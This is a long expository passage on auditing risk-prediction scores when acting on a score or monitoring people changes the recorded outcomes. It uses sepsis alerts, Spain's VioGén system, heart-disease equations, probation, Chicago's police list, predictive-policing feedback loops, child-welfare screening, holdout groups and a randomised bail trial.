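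In November 2022, Epic released a second version, which it trains on each hospital's own data. Its inputs still include medication and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 inpatient encounters in four US health systems, with a low PPV and many alerts. The first version scored 0.87 when Kamran and colleagues counted the whole stay, so an auditor can't easily interpret a figure in this range without knowing which scores came before doctors had acted. Excluding that whole-stay figure, outside validations of the first version produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A 2026 study compared care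 before and after a launch to examine a separate question, whether patients do better once a hospital switches the model on.

### Partner violence: repeat attacks under police protection

In the sepsis studies, the auditors could move the window back to a time before staff had acted. Auditors cannot do this when the score itself starts the intervention and the intervention lasts as long as the risk does.

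In Spain, a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner gets a risk level from VioGén, a computer system that the Interior Ministry launched in 2007. It covers the whole country except Catalonia and the Basque Country. A police officer fills in a form of risk indicators, such as death threats or the use of weapons, and the software adds up the weights of those present. The total places the case at one of five levels: unappreciated, low, medium, high or extreme. The level determines what protection the police provide and how soon they must reassess the case.

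*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reports that officers keep the software's risk level in 95% of cases. Of the 69,469 cases active at the end of 2021, 87% had a level of unappreciated or low, and fewer than 1% had a level of high or extreme.

The weights already reflect the effects of police protection. Each weight is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of new violence with and without an indicator (Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues, 2021, *A Twist in Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment Tools*). The developers calculated these ratios from six months of outcomes in 6,613 cases from 2015, while police were protecting many of the women. An indicator that prompted effective protection would therefore have received too small a weight, as asthma did in the pneumonia model.

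Validation studies have the same difficulty. González-Álvarez, Soldino and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Posed by Different Intimate Partner Violence Offender Types*, give an AUROC of 0.658 for the first assessment and about 0.82 for reassessments. They also followed 9,672 cases from late 2016 for 13 to 15 months and counted a man as a repeat offender if the police recorded a new incident. For the 144 men (1.5% of the sample) who spent time in prison, they subtracted that time, since a man in prison has little chance to attack his partner. They did not correct for police protection, which also limits a man's chances and which VioGén assigns according to risk. The 0.658 therefore reflects the combined effect of the score and the protection. If protection works best for the women at highest risk, the AUROC of the score alone is higher.

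Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues, one of whom works at the Interior Ministry, had a much larger set of records, with 252,689 reassessment forms from 44,655 cases. They calculated how often a new incident followed a form, by the level of protection that the police had applied:

| Protection applied | Next review due | New incident followed | If none since the last form | If one since the last form |
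|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unappreciated | 60 days, only with a protection order | 9.6% | 9.5% | 27.8% |
| Low | 60 days | 5.0% | 4.6% | 15.1% |
| Medium | 30 days | 8.1% | 6.5% | 15.8% |
| High | 7 days | 8.3% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Extreme | 72 hours | 13.2% | 6.0% | 14.9% |

In the column for women with no recent incident, the figures barely change from the low level to the extreme one. An auditor might conclude that the levels hardly sort cases by risk, or that the police protect high-risk women so well that their risk falls to that of everyone else.

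The periods also differ in length. If the police keep to the timetable, the 5.0% at the low level builds up over 60 days and the 13.2% at the extreme level over three. That is about 0.08% a day against 4.4% a day, a more than fiftyfold difference, which would make the sorting look excellent. The comparison is rough because reviews may run late, a new incident prompts a new form early, and officers who see a woman more often also hear about more incidents. The same table could result from a useless score, a good score or very effective protection.

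To train a better model, Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues needed a correct answer for every form, which they called the optimal protection level. If no incident followed, this was the level the police had applied. If one did, it was a higher level, chosen according to how quickly the incident came. The rule is cautious because it never treats a quiet period as a reason to reduce protection, so it can't identify cases where the police protected a woman too much. The police were 92.45% accurate by this measure, close to the share of forms that no new incident followed.

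Measured the same way, VioGén's own recommendation was too low on 39,269 forms, or 15.5%. But new incidents followed only about 19,300 forms, so in at least half of the supposed underestimates, an officer had applied a higher level than the software recommended and no new incident followed. The extra protection may have prevented an attack, or there may not have been one even without it.

The new model reduced the underestimates to 11.5%. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues equate the difference with 10,222 preventable cases of repeat violence, but their records do not support that number. The count can include forms with no later incident, and where an incident did follow, nobody knows whether a higher risk level would have stopped it.

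Eticas tried to audit VioGén from outside, because the ministry never granted its request for the data. It used a public record of women killed by partners or former partners between 2009 and 2019. In the regions that VioGén covers, 126 of these women had previously reported the man to the police, and 55 of them had received a protection order. Eticas counted the other 71 as false negatives, which gives a sensitivity of 44%.

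Eticas had no risk scores, so it used protection orders in their place. It acknowledges that its data reflect the whole system, including the judges who issue the orders. The record also contains only women who died. If the orders prevented half of the killings that would otherwise have happened among protected women, there would have been 110 such killings without the orders, and the sensitivity would be 110 out of 181, or 61%. If the orders prevented three quarters, the sensitivity would be 76%.

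Eticas also concluded that VioGén gives lower scores to women without children, because 6 of the 21 killed women who had no children had an order, compared with 48 of the 100 who had children. With so few women without children, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The gap could also arise with equally accurate scores for both groups if protection fails more often for mothers, because more protected mothers would then be among the dead. Several women told Eticas that they feared the contact that a violent father's custody and visiting rights would bring.

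The audit's findings were better supported where they did not depend on outcome data. Of the 31 women Eticas interviewed, over 80% described problems with the questionnaire, and 35% had never learned their risk level. Eticas also found that 73% of the women killed had never gone to the police, so VioGén never scored them.

Since 2019, VioGén has had a separate scale for the risk of homicide. Its developers report a sensitivity of 84%, a specificity (the share of women not killed whom it leaves unflagged) of 60% and a PPV of 19%. These figures imply that about one woman in ten in the test sample had been killed. In the first half of 2021, Spain recorded 70,723 reports of partner violence and 21 killings. At that rate, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV below 0.1%.

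Researchers cited by Eticas consider a control group impossible for legal, ethical and social reasons. Without one or a substitute, auditors cannot use the records to separate the accuracy of VioGén's risk levels from the effect of the protection that follows them.

### Heart disease: testing the excuse

The defence of the Pooled Cohort Equations has been examined more directly than that of most risk scores. The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association published the equations in 2013. They estimate a person's chance of a first heart attack, stroke or death from heart disease within ten years, based on factors such as age, cholesterol, blood pressure and smoking. US guidelines suggested that doctors consider statins, which lower cholesterol, once the estimated risk reached 7.5%.

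The researchers Paul Ridker and Nancy Cook objected almost at once that the equations predicted too many events. *Prediction of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease mortality in a nationally representative cohort* reports that they put the excess at 75 to 150% in three large groups of patients. The American College of Cardiology's *Why Risk Calculators Produce Different Answers* (2015) lists several explanations from the developers. Many people at high risk now take statins, which prevent some of the predicted events. The studies might also have missed events, and they relied on participants to report some of their own risk factors.

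The statin explanation is that the score looks wrong because people acted on the risk. This is a hypothesis that an auditor can begin to test with arithmetic. If the equations predict R times as many events as the records contain, and treatment explains the whole gap, then treatment prevented a share of 1 − 1/R of the events that would otherwise have happened. For a ratio of 1.9, that share is 47%. If half of the people took the drug and had the same risk as the rest, the drug would have to prevent about 95% of their events.

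Cook and Ridker (2014), in *Further insight into the cardiovascular risk calculator*, ran a fuller test using data from the Women's Health Study. In the early 1990s, the study enrolled women aged 45 to 79 who had no heart disease or cancer, and it followed them for a median of ten years. Among the 27,542 women with complete data, 632 had an event. The equations predicted an average risk of 3.6%, but the observed risk was 2.2%.

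Cook and Ridker then estimated what the event rates would have been if no woman had taken statins or had a procedure to reopen her arteries. They also allowed for confounding by indication, which is doctors' tendency to treat women at higher risk. Ignoring this would understate how many events the treated women would have had without treatment.

| Predicted ten-year risk | Predicted ÷ observed, as recorded | Predicted ÷ observed, adjusted for treatment |
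|---|---|---|
| Below 7.5% (two groups) | 1.90 or more | 1.80 or more |
| 7.5% or above (two groups) | over 1.40 | over 1.30 |

Treatment explained roughly a ninth of the excess in the lower groups and a quarter in the higher ones. The gap was also widest among low-risk women, which counts against the statin explanation because statin use rose with risk. Missed events were an unlikely cause as well, because the study had 97.2% follow-up and would have needed about 60% more events to match the prediction. The women reported their own blood pressure, and the analysis could not determine whether self-reported risk factors contributed to the gap.

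The American College of Cardiology's commentary offered a different explanation. The participants were mostly white, well-educated health professionals who had volunteered for a trial, and such people are healthier than average. The commentary estimated that their event rates would be 30 to 50% below those of a representative population. Equations that were accurate for the country would therefore overpredict these women's risk by a factor of about 1.4 to 2, which covers most of the gap.

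This explanation can also be tested in other populations. In *Response to Comment on the Reports of Over-estimation of ASCVD Risk* (2014), Cook and Ridker pointed out that the equations predicted too many events in all five outside groups examined by then, three of which were meant to represent the US population. Crawford's *Predictive Accuracy of the New Risk Equation* describes a later evaluation that followed more than 300,000 people for five years and again found that the equations markedly overestimated risk. Healthy volunteers may explain the gap in the Women's Health Study, but not all of these results.

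One failed test does not rule out the statin explanation in other populations. *Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Models and Scores in the Era of Personalized Medicine* reports that in the first validation, on a population similar to the one behind the equations, predicted and observed events agreed well below a predicted risk of 7.5%, but the equations predicted too many events above it. Statins would produce this pattern, but other faults could too. Treatment also changes over time, so an adjustment that suits women who enrolled in the 1990s may be too small for people who enrolled later.

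The answer affects what doctors should do next. If statins caused the low event rates, lowering the predictions would lead doctors to withdraw the drugs that kept those rates low, as happened with the refitted model in the example of the 200 flagged people. If the equations were too high from the start, lowering the predictions makes them more accurate. A newer set of equations, PREVENT, assigns lower risks. MDedge's *Did Statin Decision Making Just Get Harder* describes one group's estimate that about 14 million US adults would no longer reach the 7.5% threshold. Because statins and blood pressure drugs also prevent heart attacks in these people, the group estimated that adopting the new equations while keeping the old thresholds would lead to more than 100,000 additional heart attacks.

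## When monitoring raises the number of recorded events

The audits of sepsis, partner violence and heart disease scores mainly concerned whether interventions had prevented events. Closer monitoring can instead distort the records by increasing the number of events detected. Probation studies provide the clearest measurements of this detection effect because researchers randomly chose whom officers would watch more closely.

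### Closer supervision by lot

Under intensive supervision, a probation or parole officer meets an offender often, orders drug tests without warning and strictly enforces the conditions of release. In *Evaluating Intensive Supervision Probation/Parole*, Petersilia and Turner (1993) report on 14 such programmes in nine US states between 1986 and 1991. They randomly assigned about 2,000 adults to a programme or to another sanction, usually ordinary supervision. Officers met people in the programmes 5.8 times a month on average, and people on ordinary supervision 1.6 times.

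Because a lottery assigned people to the programmes or to ordinary supervision, the groups were about equally likely to offend at the start. Within a year, 65% of people in the programmes and 38% of those on ordinary supervision had committed a technical violation, meaning a breach of their conditions such as missing a curfew or failing a drug test. Police had arrested 37% of people in the programmes and 33% of those on ordinary supervision.

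These averages do not cover the same places. The programme averages include all 14 sites, but the averages for ordinary supervision come from only eight. A simple average across those eight sites gives a fairer comparison:

| Within one year | Intensive supervision | Ordinary supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Any technical violation | 61% | 43% |
| Any arrest | 36% | 29% |

The lottery was in effect an uninformative risk score. If an auditor treated assignment to a programme as a flag, and the two groups were the same size, the flag's AUROC would be 0.59 for technical violations and 0.54 for arrests, instead of 0.50.

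In Houston, 81% of people in the programme had a technical violation, compared with 33% on ordinary supervision. Arrest rates were similar, at 44% and 40%, but 21% of the programme group went back to prison for technical violations, compared with 4% of the others. An auditor who counted returns to prison as failures would have concluded the programme group was far more dangerous.

Petersilia and Turner checked whether technical violations were an early sign of crime. In California and Texas, they found that people with technical violations were no more likely than others to be arrested for new crimes. Across all the sites, the two groups had similar conviction rates.

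Arrests are harder to interpret. In the eight sites, about a quarter more people were arrested under intensive supervision. The two groups may have offended equally, with police about a quarter more likely to catch those in the programmes. Or supervision may have cut offending by a fifth while making each offender over 50% more likely to be caught. Petersilia and Turner warn that official records of reoffending measure enforcement as well as crime. In interviews at one California site, people in the programme thought officers were more likely to catch them breaking rules, especially those about drugs. That belief might also deter crime. In Ventura County, also in California, police arrested 32% of the programme group and 53% of the comparison group, the reverse of the usual pattern.

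### Chicago's list of likely victims

In March 2013, the Chicago Police Department put 426 people on its Strategic Subjects List. The model behind the list estimated a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim based on how many homicide victims the person was linked to through arrests. A person was linked to a victim if the two had been arrested together, or if each had been arrested with the same third person. Police staff then adjusted the list by hand, and each district's commander decided what to do about the people on it.

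*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated this first version of the list. Commanders had almost no guidance, and most simply told officers to make contact with listed people. The department would not choose people for the list at random, so the researchers built a comparison group from 17,754 people with at least one link to a homicide victim. They gave more weight to those who most resembled the people on the list in age, arrest record and risk score.

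Over the next year, the groups did not differ significantly in their chance of being shot or killed. But people on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. They were also about 50% more likely to have at least one contact card, the form officers use to record a stop or conversation.

Saunders and colleagues found that the extra contact explained almost none of the link between the list and shooting arrests. The police department suggested another explanation: officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. This could make a listed person more likely to be arrested without any increase in contact or offending.

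This result rests on few arrests, nine among people on the list and five in the matched group. After the weighting, people on the list still had somewhat higher risk scores, although the analysis adjusted for this. The list might also have provoked violence. Saunders and colleagues thought that unlikely, but they knew the date of the shooting for only five of the nine listed people.

Counts of gunshot victims are a more independent check on the list than shooting arrests. Arrests depend on whom detectives suspect, and the list influenced their suspicions. Victims generally come to the attention of police and hospitals whether or not they are on the list. The first version performed poorly on this measure. Only three of the 405 people killed in Chicago over the following year were on it, and its sensitivity and PPV for homicide were both about 0.7%.

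The department later cited arrests as evidence that the list worked. According to Chicago magazine, the department said that 80% of the people arrested over shootings in 2016 were on the list, as were three out of four shooting victims. If detectives still searched the list for suspects, the 80% partly reflects where they looked. The figure for victims is better evidence, but a longer list includes a larger share of victims even if its predictions are no better, and an auditor would need to know who was on it before each shooting. The magazine noted that nobody outside the department could verify the list's accuracy.

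### Patrols that confirm their own map

Some police departments use software that scores places instead of people, and send patrols where it predicts crime. The patrols record crimes, and the software learns from the new records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses what happens when this cycle repeats.

Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, and a patrol in either one finds an incident one time in ten. Past policing has left 60 recorded incidents in A and 40 in B. Each day the department divides 100 patrols in proportion to the records:

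| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents at the start | 60 | 40 |
| Patrols on each day | 60 | 40 |
| New incidents recorded each day | 6 | 4 |
| Recorded incidents after 100 days | 660 | 440 |
| Incidents found per patrol | 0.1 | 0.1 |

After 100 days, district A still has 60% of the records, so the forecast appears to be exactly right. The gap between the districts has grown from 20 recorded incidents to 220, although their crime rates are the same. Only the last row, which adjusts for how often officers went to each district, shows that the rates are equal.

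Ensign and colleagues model the process as draws from an urn, in which each ball is a recorded crime and its colour is the district. Each day one officer visits a district picked at random, with a probability equal to that district's share of the records. If the officer finds a crime, the record for that district grows by one. When the districts have equal crime, each district's long-run share of visits is random, and its distribution depends only on the starting counts.

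With two records in A and one in B, there is a 75% chance that A ends up with most of the visits and a 19% chance that it gets more than 90% of them. There is a 10% chance that its share settles between 45% and 55%. More data does not correct the error, because the early records determine where the later data come from.

In the long run, the model amplifies small differences in crime. If a visit finds crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second district. In this simplest version, that can take a very long time. Starting from equal counts, the first district's records would typically have to grow more than three-billion-fold before the second district held 90% of all records.

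The drift is much faster if the software discards old incident records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use, and gave each past record a 1% chance of being deleted each day. The busier area should have received 57% of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving all of them. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it.

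Their correction discards a larger share of the incidents discovered in districts where officers were more likely to be. In the example, the department would keep 40% of A's six daily incidents and 60% of B's four, leaving 2.4 in each. This is a form of inverse probability weighting, in which observed cases count more if they were less likely to be observed. In simulations with this correction, the estimates moved towards the true rates.

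The correction needs overlap, since a district that officers never visit has no recorded incidents to reweight. It also assumes that patrols are equally good at finding crime in every district. If officers stop more people per visit in district A, they will record more incidents per patrol there even if crime is no higher.

### A score that predicts its own agency's decisions

An agency can also create the outcome it uses to judge a score. Since August 2016, child welfare call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide whether to send an investigator when someone reports suspected neglect. The tool uses county records, including those on past child welfare cases, jail and juvenile probation, to give each child on the report a score from 1 to 20. The screener sees only the highest score on the report or a label based on it.

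*Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) describes the software's default decisions. The software selects an investigation if the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16. It selects no investigation if the score is 12 or less and all the children are at least seven. Supervisors can override either default.

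The second version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates the chance that a court will order a child's removal from home within two years (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). On its web page, also titled *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county calls the score an estimate of the child's likelihood of harm in that time. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection that tested a similar tool, which also predicts removal.

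The second version had an AUROC of 0.76 for removal. A judge orders the removal, but the case reaches the judge through the agency that received the report. The agency may respond more strongly to families with a history in the jail or child welfare records, and the tool uses that history as an input. The tool could therefore predict removal well by predicting the agency's response, without predicting which children will come to harm. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge this concern and call true rates of maltreatment very difficult, if not impossible, to determine.

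The labels are also selective, because a removal usually requires an investigation first. The developers had 82,211 records of children on reports from 2010 to 2014, and they trained the model on the 45,801 whose reports led to an investigation. This avoids labeling uninvestigated families as safe, but it leaves out almost half of the records.

Once screeners use the score, it influences which families can have the outcome. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and about three quarters of the highest-risk ones before the tool's launch. If all the families had been alike, and removal had required an investigation, that difference alone would have made removals about 1.5 times as common among the high scorers. The default to investigate high-scoring reports widens the difference. *The Devil is in the Details*,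 the American Civil Liberties Union's audit of the tool, calls this a feedback loop and questions how anyone can tell when the tool is wrong.

The county replies that investigators and caseworkers never see the score, so it cannot sway their decision about removal. The score can still affect the outcome through screeners, because investigators meet only the families that screeners send them. Studies comparing decisions before and after the launch measure what the tool changed, not whether its predictions were right.

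### Outcomes recorded elsewhere

One remedy is to check the score against events that someone other than the agency records, whether or not the agency acted. Vaithianathan and colleagues linked the children's records to those of UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most children in the county use. They compared the odds of a hospital or emergency visit after high-risk reports with the odds after all other reports. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

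| Reason for the visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The score carries some information about harm that the child welfare agency did not record, but the association is weaker than an AUROC of 0.76 might suggest. The high-risk rule covered 24% of reports. With an odds ratio of 1.46, those reports would account for about 32% of the reports followed by an abuse injury, compared with 24% for a random selection of the same size.

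Cancer was meant to be a placebo test, since neglect does not cause it and a neglect score should not predict it. Vaithianathan and colleagues saw no strong correlation and concluded that the tool identified only children at risk of abuse-related injuries. Their conclusion fits the result for all children together, where the ratio of 1.23 could be due to chance. For children who were not Black, however, the ratio of 1.68 was statistically significant and slightly higher than the ratio for abuse injuries. High-scoring families in this group may have been sicker in general, or more likely to use this hospital, and either would also raise the figures for injuries.

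Separate records reduce the detection effect, but they do not show what would have happened without intervention. The reports in this check came before the tool's launch, so the score had not influenced any decisions. But screeners were already sending investigators to many of the families that would have scored high, and some of those investigations may have prevented injuries. In an audit after the launch, the score would influence which children received that protection.

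Records from outside the agency can also depend on its involvement. A doctor may be quicker to call a broken arm abuse if child welfare staff are already working with the family. Counting all injuries avoids that judgement but includes many accidents unrelated to neglect.

### Inspecting cases at random

When no outside record exists, an agency can inspect a random sample of unflagged cases. In the urn model, an officer who visits districts at random learns their true crime rates, because past records no longer affect where the officer goes. Cases that staff choose themselves are a poor substitute. Allegheny's screeners used to investigate almost half of the lowest-risk reports, but they may have chosen them because something in the call worried them.

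Tax authorities face this problem because they check few returns and don't choose most of them at random. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) reports that the US Internal Revenue Service's audit rate for 2014 had a spike among taxpayers with almost no income, about 1.2% of whom were audited. Excluding audits from projects that check eligibility for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers, the rate is about 0.7%. Errors in claims for this credit will therefore be common in the audit records even if other errors are more common among unchecked returns. The agency's National Research Program audits randomly chosen returns, so the agency can use it to estimate those other errors.

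Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims. Its score flags 1,000 of them, and inspectors find errors in 200, so the PPV is 20%. That figure alone cannot show whether the score is any good. The agency then inspects 500 of the other 9,000 claims at random:

| Errors found in the 500 random inspections | Estimated errors among all unflagged claims | Estimated sensitivity of the score |
|---|---|---|
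| 5 | 90 | 69% |
| 40 | 720 | 22% |
| 100 | 1,800 | 10% |

In the last row, unflagged claims contain errors as often as flagged ones, so the score does no better than picking a tenth of the claims at random. In the middle row, a sample of 500 leaves a margin of about 2.4 points around the 8% error rate, so the sensitivity could be from about 18% to 28%.

Auditing for rare events requires much larger samples. If one unflagged claim in 500 contains a serious fraud, there is a 37% chance that 500 random inspections will find none. An agency that found none could conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.6%, which would still allow for 54 such frauds among the 9,000 claims.

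The two sets of inspections also have to be equally thorough. If inspectors know which claims the score flagged, they may look harder at those, which brings the detection effect back. An agency can prevent this by mixing the random cases with the flagged ones and hiding the scores. Even then, inspectors will miss some errors, such as undeclared cash income. If the score flags mainly the kinds of error that inspectors are good at finding, it will look more accurate than it is.

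In child welfare, random inspection would mean sending investigators to families the agency would otherwise have left alone. This would intrude on those families, and the agency's own staff would still judge what counts as neglect. The sample would also exclude children nobody had reported.

Random inspection of unflagged cases cannot reveal errors that the flag has prevented. If the benefits agency writes to all 1,000 flagged claimants before inspecting them, and half of those with errors correct their claims, the PPV halves, as it did in the example of the 200 flagged people. To measure the letter's effect, the agency would have to withhold it from some flagged claimants chosen at random.

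## Withholding the score or the action at random

An auditor can fill the gap in ordinary records by randomly choosing some flagged people to go without the intervention. Suppose a computer randomly picks 20 of the 200 flagged people in the earlier example as a holdout group, and staff act only on the other 180. The holdout group's untreated risk is 40%, like that of all flagged people, so about 8 of the 20 have the event, and the auditor estimates the score's PPV at 8 out of 20, or 40%.

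About 18 of the other 180, or 10%, have the event. The intervention lowers the event rate from 40% to 10%, so the auditor also learns that acting on a flag prevents about three quarters of the events.

Estimating the sensitivity also requires weighting the holdout group. Each flagged person had a one in ten chance of being held out, so each held-out person counts as ten, and the group's 8 events count as 80. Nobody acted on the 800 unflagged people, so their 40 events need no adjustment. The estimated sensitivity is 80 out of 120, or 67%, which matches the true figure.

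When the score or the action is withheld at random, the auditor can use inverse probability weighting with a probability they chose. With ordinary records, the auditor has to estimate that probability and assume overlap and no unmeasured confounding, but randomization guarantees both conditions. Consistency still fails if nurses know the scores of held-out patients and watch the high scorers more closely.

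The holdout costs about 6 extra events, because 8 of the 20 people have the event instead of 2. A larger holdout buys precision at a higher price:

| Flagged people held out | Events expected among them | Standard error of the PPV | Extra events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 11 points | 6 |
| 50 | 20 | 7 points | 15 |
| 100 | 40 | 5 points | 30 |

The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. With 20 people held out, the number of events could easily range from 4 to 12 by chance, which would put the sensitivity between 50% and 75%. Halving the standard error requires holding out four times as many people.

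The auditor can also vary the chance of being held out. Suppose 50 of the flagged people have an untreated risk of 70% and the other 150 have a risk of 30%, which again makes 80 events. The auditor could hold out 1 in 25 of the first group and 1 in 5 of the second, and weight their events by 25 and 5. The estimate is about as precise as before. This design leaves two of the highest-risk people without help instead of five, but raises the total number of extra events from 6 to about 8. If the auditor exempts the highest-risk people altogether, overlap fails for them, and the data again contain no evidence about untreated outcomes in the cases that matter most.

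### What to randomise

The 20 people in this example had scores that staff deliberately did not act on. An auditor can instead randomise whether staff see the score, or which hospitals, courts or teams use it. These designs produce different comparisons.

Randomising the action gives the most direct test of the prediction because it reveals Y(0), the outcome without the action, for a fair sample of flagged people. It also measures how well the action works on them, but not whether staff make better decisions with the score than without it.

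Hiding the score from staff in randomly chosen cases lets an auditor measure that improvement. Staff will still treat some of the people whose scores are hidden. Suppose scores are hidden for 100 flagged people, and staff, on their own judgement, treat 30 of them without regard to risk. About 28 of the 70 untreated people and 3 of the 30 treated people have the event, so the PPV is 31%. That is the event rate to expect among flagged people in a hospital without the score, but it understates their 40% risk without treatment. To measure the benefit of the score, the auditor has to compare everyone whose score was hidden with everyone whose score was shown, whether or not they were flagged. Unflagged people are included because a low score can also change care, by reassuring a doctor who would otherwise have intervened.

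If the same staff handle both groups, they may learn from the scores they see and apply what they learned to cases where the score is hidden. Assigning whole sites or teams to one group prevents this, which is one reason to prefer the cluster randomised trial that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommended. However, such a trial needs more patients, because people at one site resemble each other and each extra person adds less information. With 20 wards of 500 patients, and 2% of the variation in outcomes lying between wards, the 10,000 patients provide only as much information as about 900 patients assigned individually.

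### Silent mode

A hospital can also run a new score on live cases without showing it to anyone. *Artificial intelligence in context*, a commentary that introduces an international consortium on such trials, calls this a silent or shadow trial. The software runs in the hospital's real systems but does not affect care, so staff can check its accuracy, choose a threshold, test how it would fit into their work and look for differences between patient groups.

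Silent mode is in effect a holdout group that contains everyone. In the example, a year of silent running would produce 200 flags and, if doctors were not already treating the flagged patients, 80 events among them. No patient loses existing care, but every patient waits longer for any benefit from the score. Silent mode helps less in a court, because judges still detain some defendants and outcomes are observed only for those they release.

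The silent results describe the period before launch, and they start to go out of date on the day the score goes live. Staff then act on the flags, so a PPV of 10% in the first live year does not contradict a silent PPV of 40%. The score's inputs can change too, for instance if an alert prompts doctors to order more tests and the score uses test orders. Three years later, the hospital may still record 20 events among 200 flagged people. The old silent results cannot show whether the score is still as good, with the intervention preventing 60 of 80 events, or has become less accurate, so that only 40 events would have happened and the intervention now prevents half of them.

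A holdout group that continues after launch can distinguish these explanations, because about 40% of its members would have the event under one and 20% under the other. With 20 people a year in the group, the hospital would need several years of data to be fairly sure which explanation was right, whereas in silent mode it could have studied all 200 people at once.

### How many people to hold out

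A hospital needs far more held-out people to refit a score than to check one, because a model has to learn how each input affects the risk. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating*, treat the size of the holdout as a trade-off between two costs. People in the holdout lose the benefit of the current score. Everyone else loses if the next score is inaccurate because it learned from too few people. The total cost is

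ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

where N is the whole population, n is the number held out, k₁ is the average cost per person without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost per person with a score trained on n people. As n grows, k₂(n) falls, but by less and less.

Here is an illustration with 100,000 people. Suppose that a perfectly fitted score would prevent 60 events per 1,000 people, as in the running example. Suppose also that a score trained on n people lets through an extra 15/n events per person:

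| People held out | Extra events among them | Extra events among the rest, from a less accurate score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 15 | 5,985 | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 1,485 | 1,545 |
| 5,000 | 300 | 285 | 585 |
| 20,000 | 1,200 | 60 | 1,260 |

With 250 people held out, the new score is so poor that the hospital would do just as well without one. The best holdout size is 5,000 people. This size grows with the square root of the population, so it would be 10,000 for a population of 400,000.

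Risks also drift over time, so the hospital has to update more than once. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen schedule, the total cost grows only as the two-thirds power of the population. Leaving out constants, if the hospital updates every δ years, the yearly cost has three parts:

- n/δ, for the people held out at each of the 1/δ updates
- N/n, for the errors that remain because each score learned from only n people
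- δN, for the drift that builds up between updates

Choosing n = N^(1/3) and δ = N^(−1/3) makes each part equal to N^(2/3). If the population grows eightfold, the cost grows fourfold, so the cost per person halves. If the hospital never updates its score, or refits it on people whose care the old score changed, the cost grows at least in proportion to the population.

The proof assumes that the risk drifts smoothly, that the harm from a score is proportional to its mean squared error, and that this error shrinks as 1/n. It also requires more frequent updates as the population grows, which is unrealistic if the outcome takes months to appear. On a fixed schedule, the best holdout size grows as the square root of N, as in the table. The harm from drift then stays proportional to the population, but this would be true even if the hospital could learn from untreated outcomes without harming anyone.

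Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply the method to ASPRE, a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women at high risk, so a hospital can't safely refit the score on its ordinary records. In the holdout group, nobody would calculate the score at the first scan, and doctors would follow the best practice without it, which could still include aspirin. The estimated best size for this group is 10,271 women (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438) out of about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, or about one in 39. To make this estimate, a hospital has to know how much harm a slightly worse score does, which Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues say is the hardest quantity to measure. They suggest expert opinion as one source.

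### Bail hearings in Dane County

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) rates the risk that a person awaiting trial will miss a court date or commit a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and adds a flag for the risk of a new violent crime. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a formula turned the scores and the flag into a recommendation for either a signature bond, where the defendant signs a promise to return to court and pays nothing, or cash bail, where the defendant has to deposit money to be released.

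Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, randomised whether the judge saw the scores and the recommendation. Clerks calculated them in every case but handed over the printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors could not manipulate this, because only the clerk who assigned the numbers knew them in advance. The results for the first year, with 12 months of follow-up, were:

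| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent criminal activity | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The score made little difference overall to what judges decided or to what defendants did afterwards.

The trial can also show whether judges made fewer mistakes with the score, although some of their mistakes are invisible. A judge can give a signature bond to someone who then misses court, which the records show. A judge can also demand cash from someone who would have returned without it, which they don't show. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way round this. The needless demands for cash equal everyone who would have returned on a signature bond, minus those who got one and did return.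 Nobody knows how many people would have returned, but random assignment makes their share the same in both groups on average, so it cancels when the auditor subtracts one group from the other:

change in mistakes = change in (signature bond, missed court) − change in (signature bond, returned)

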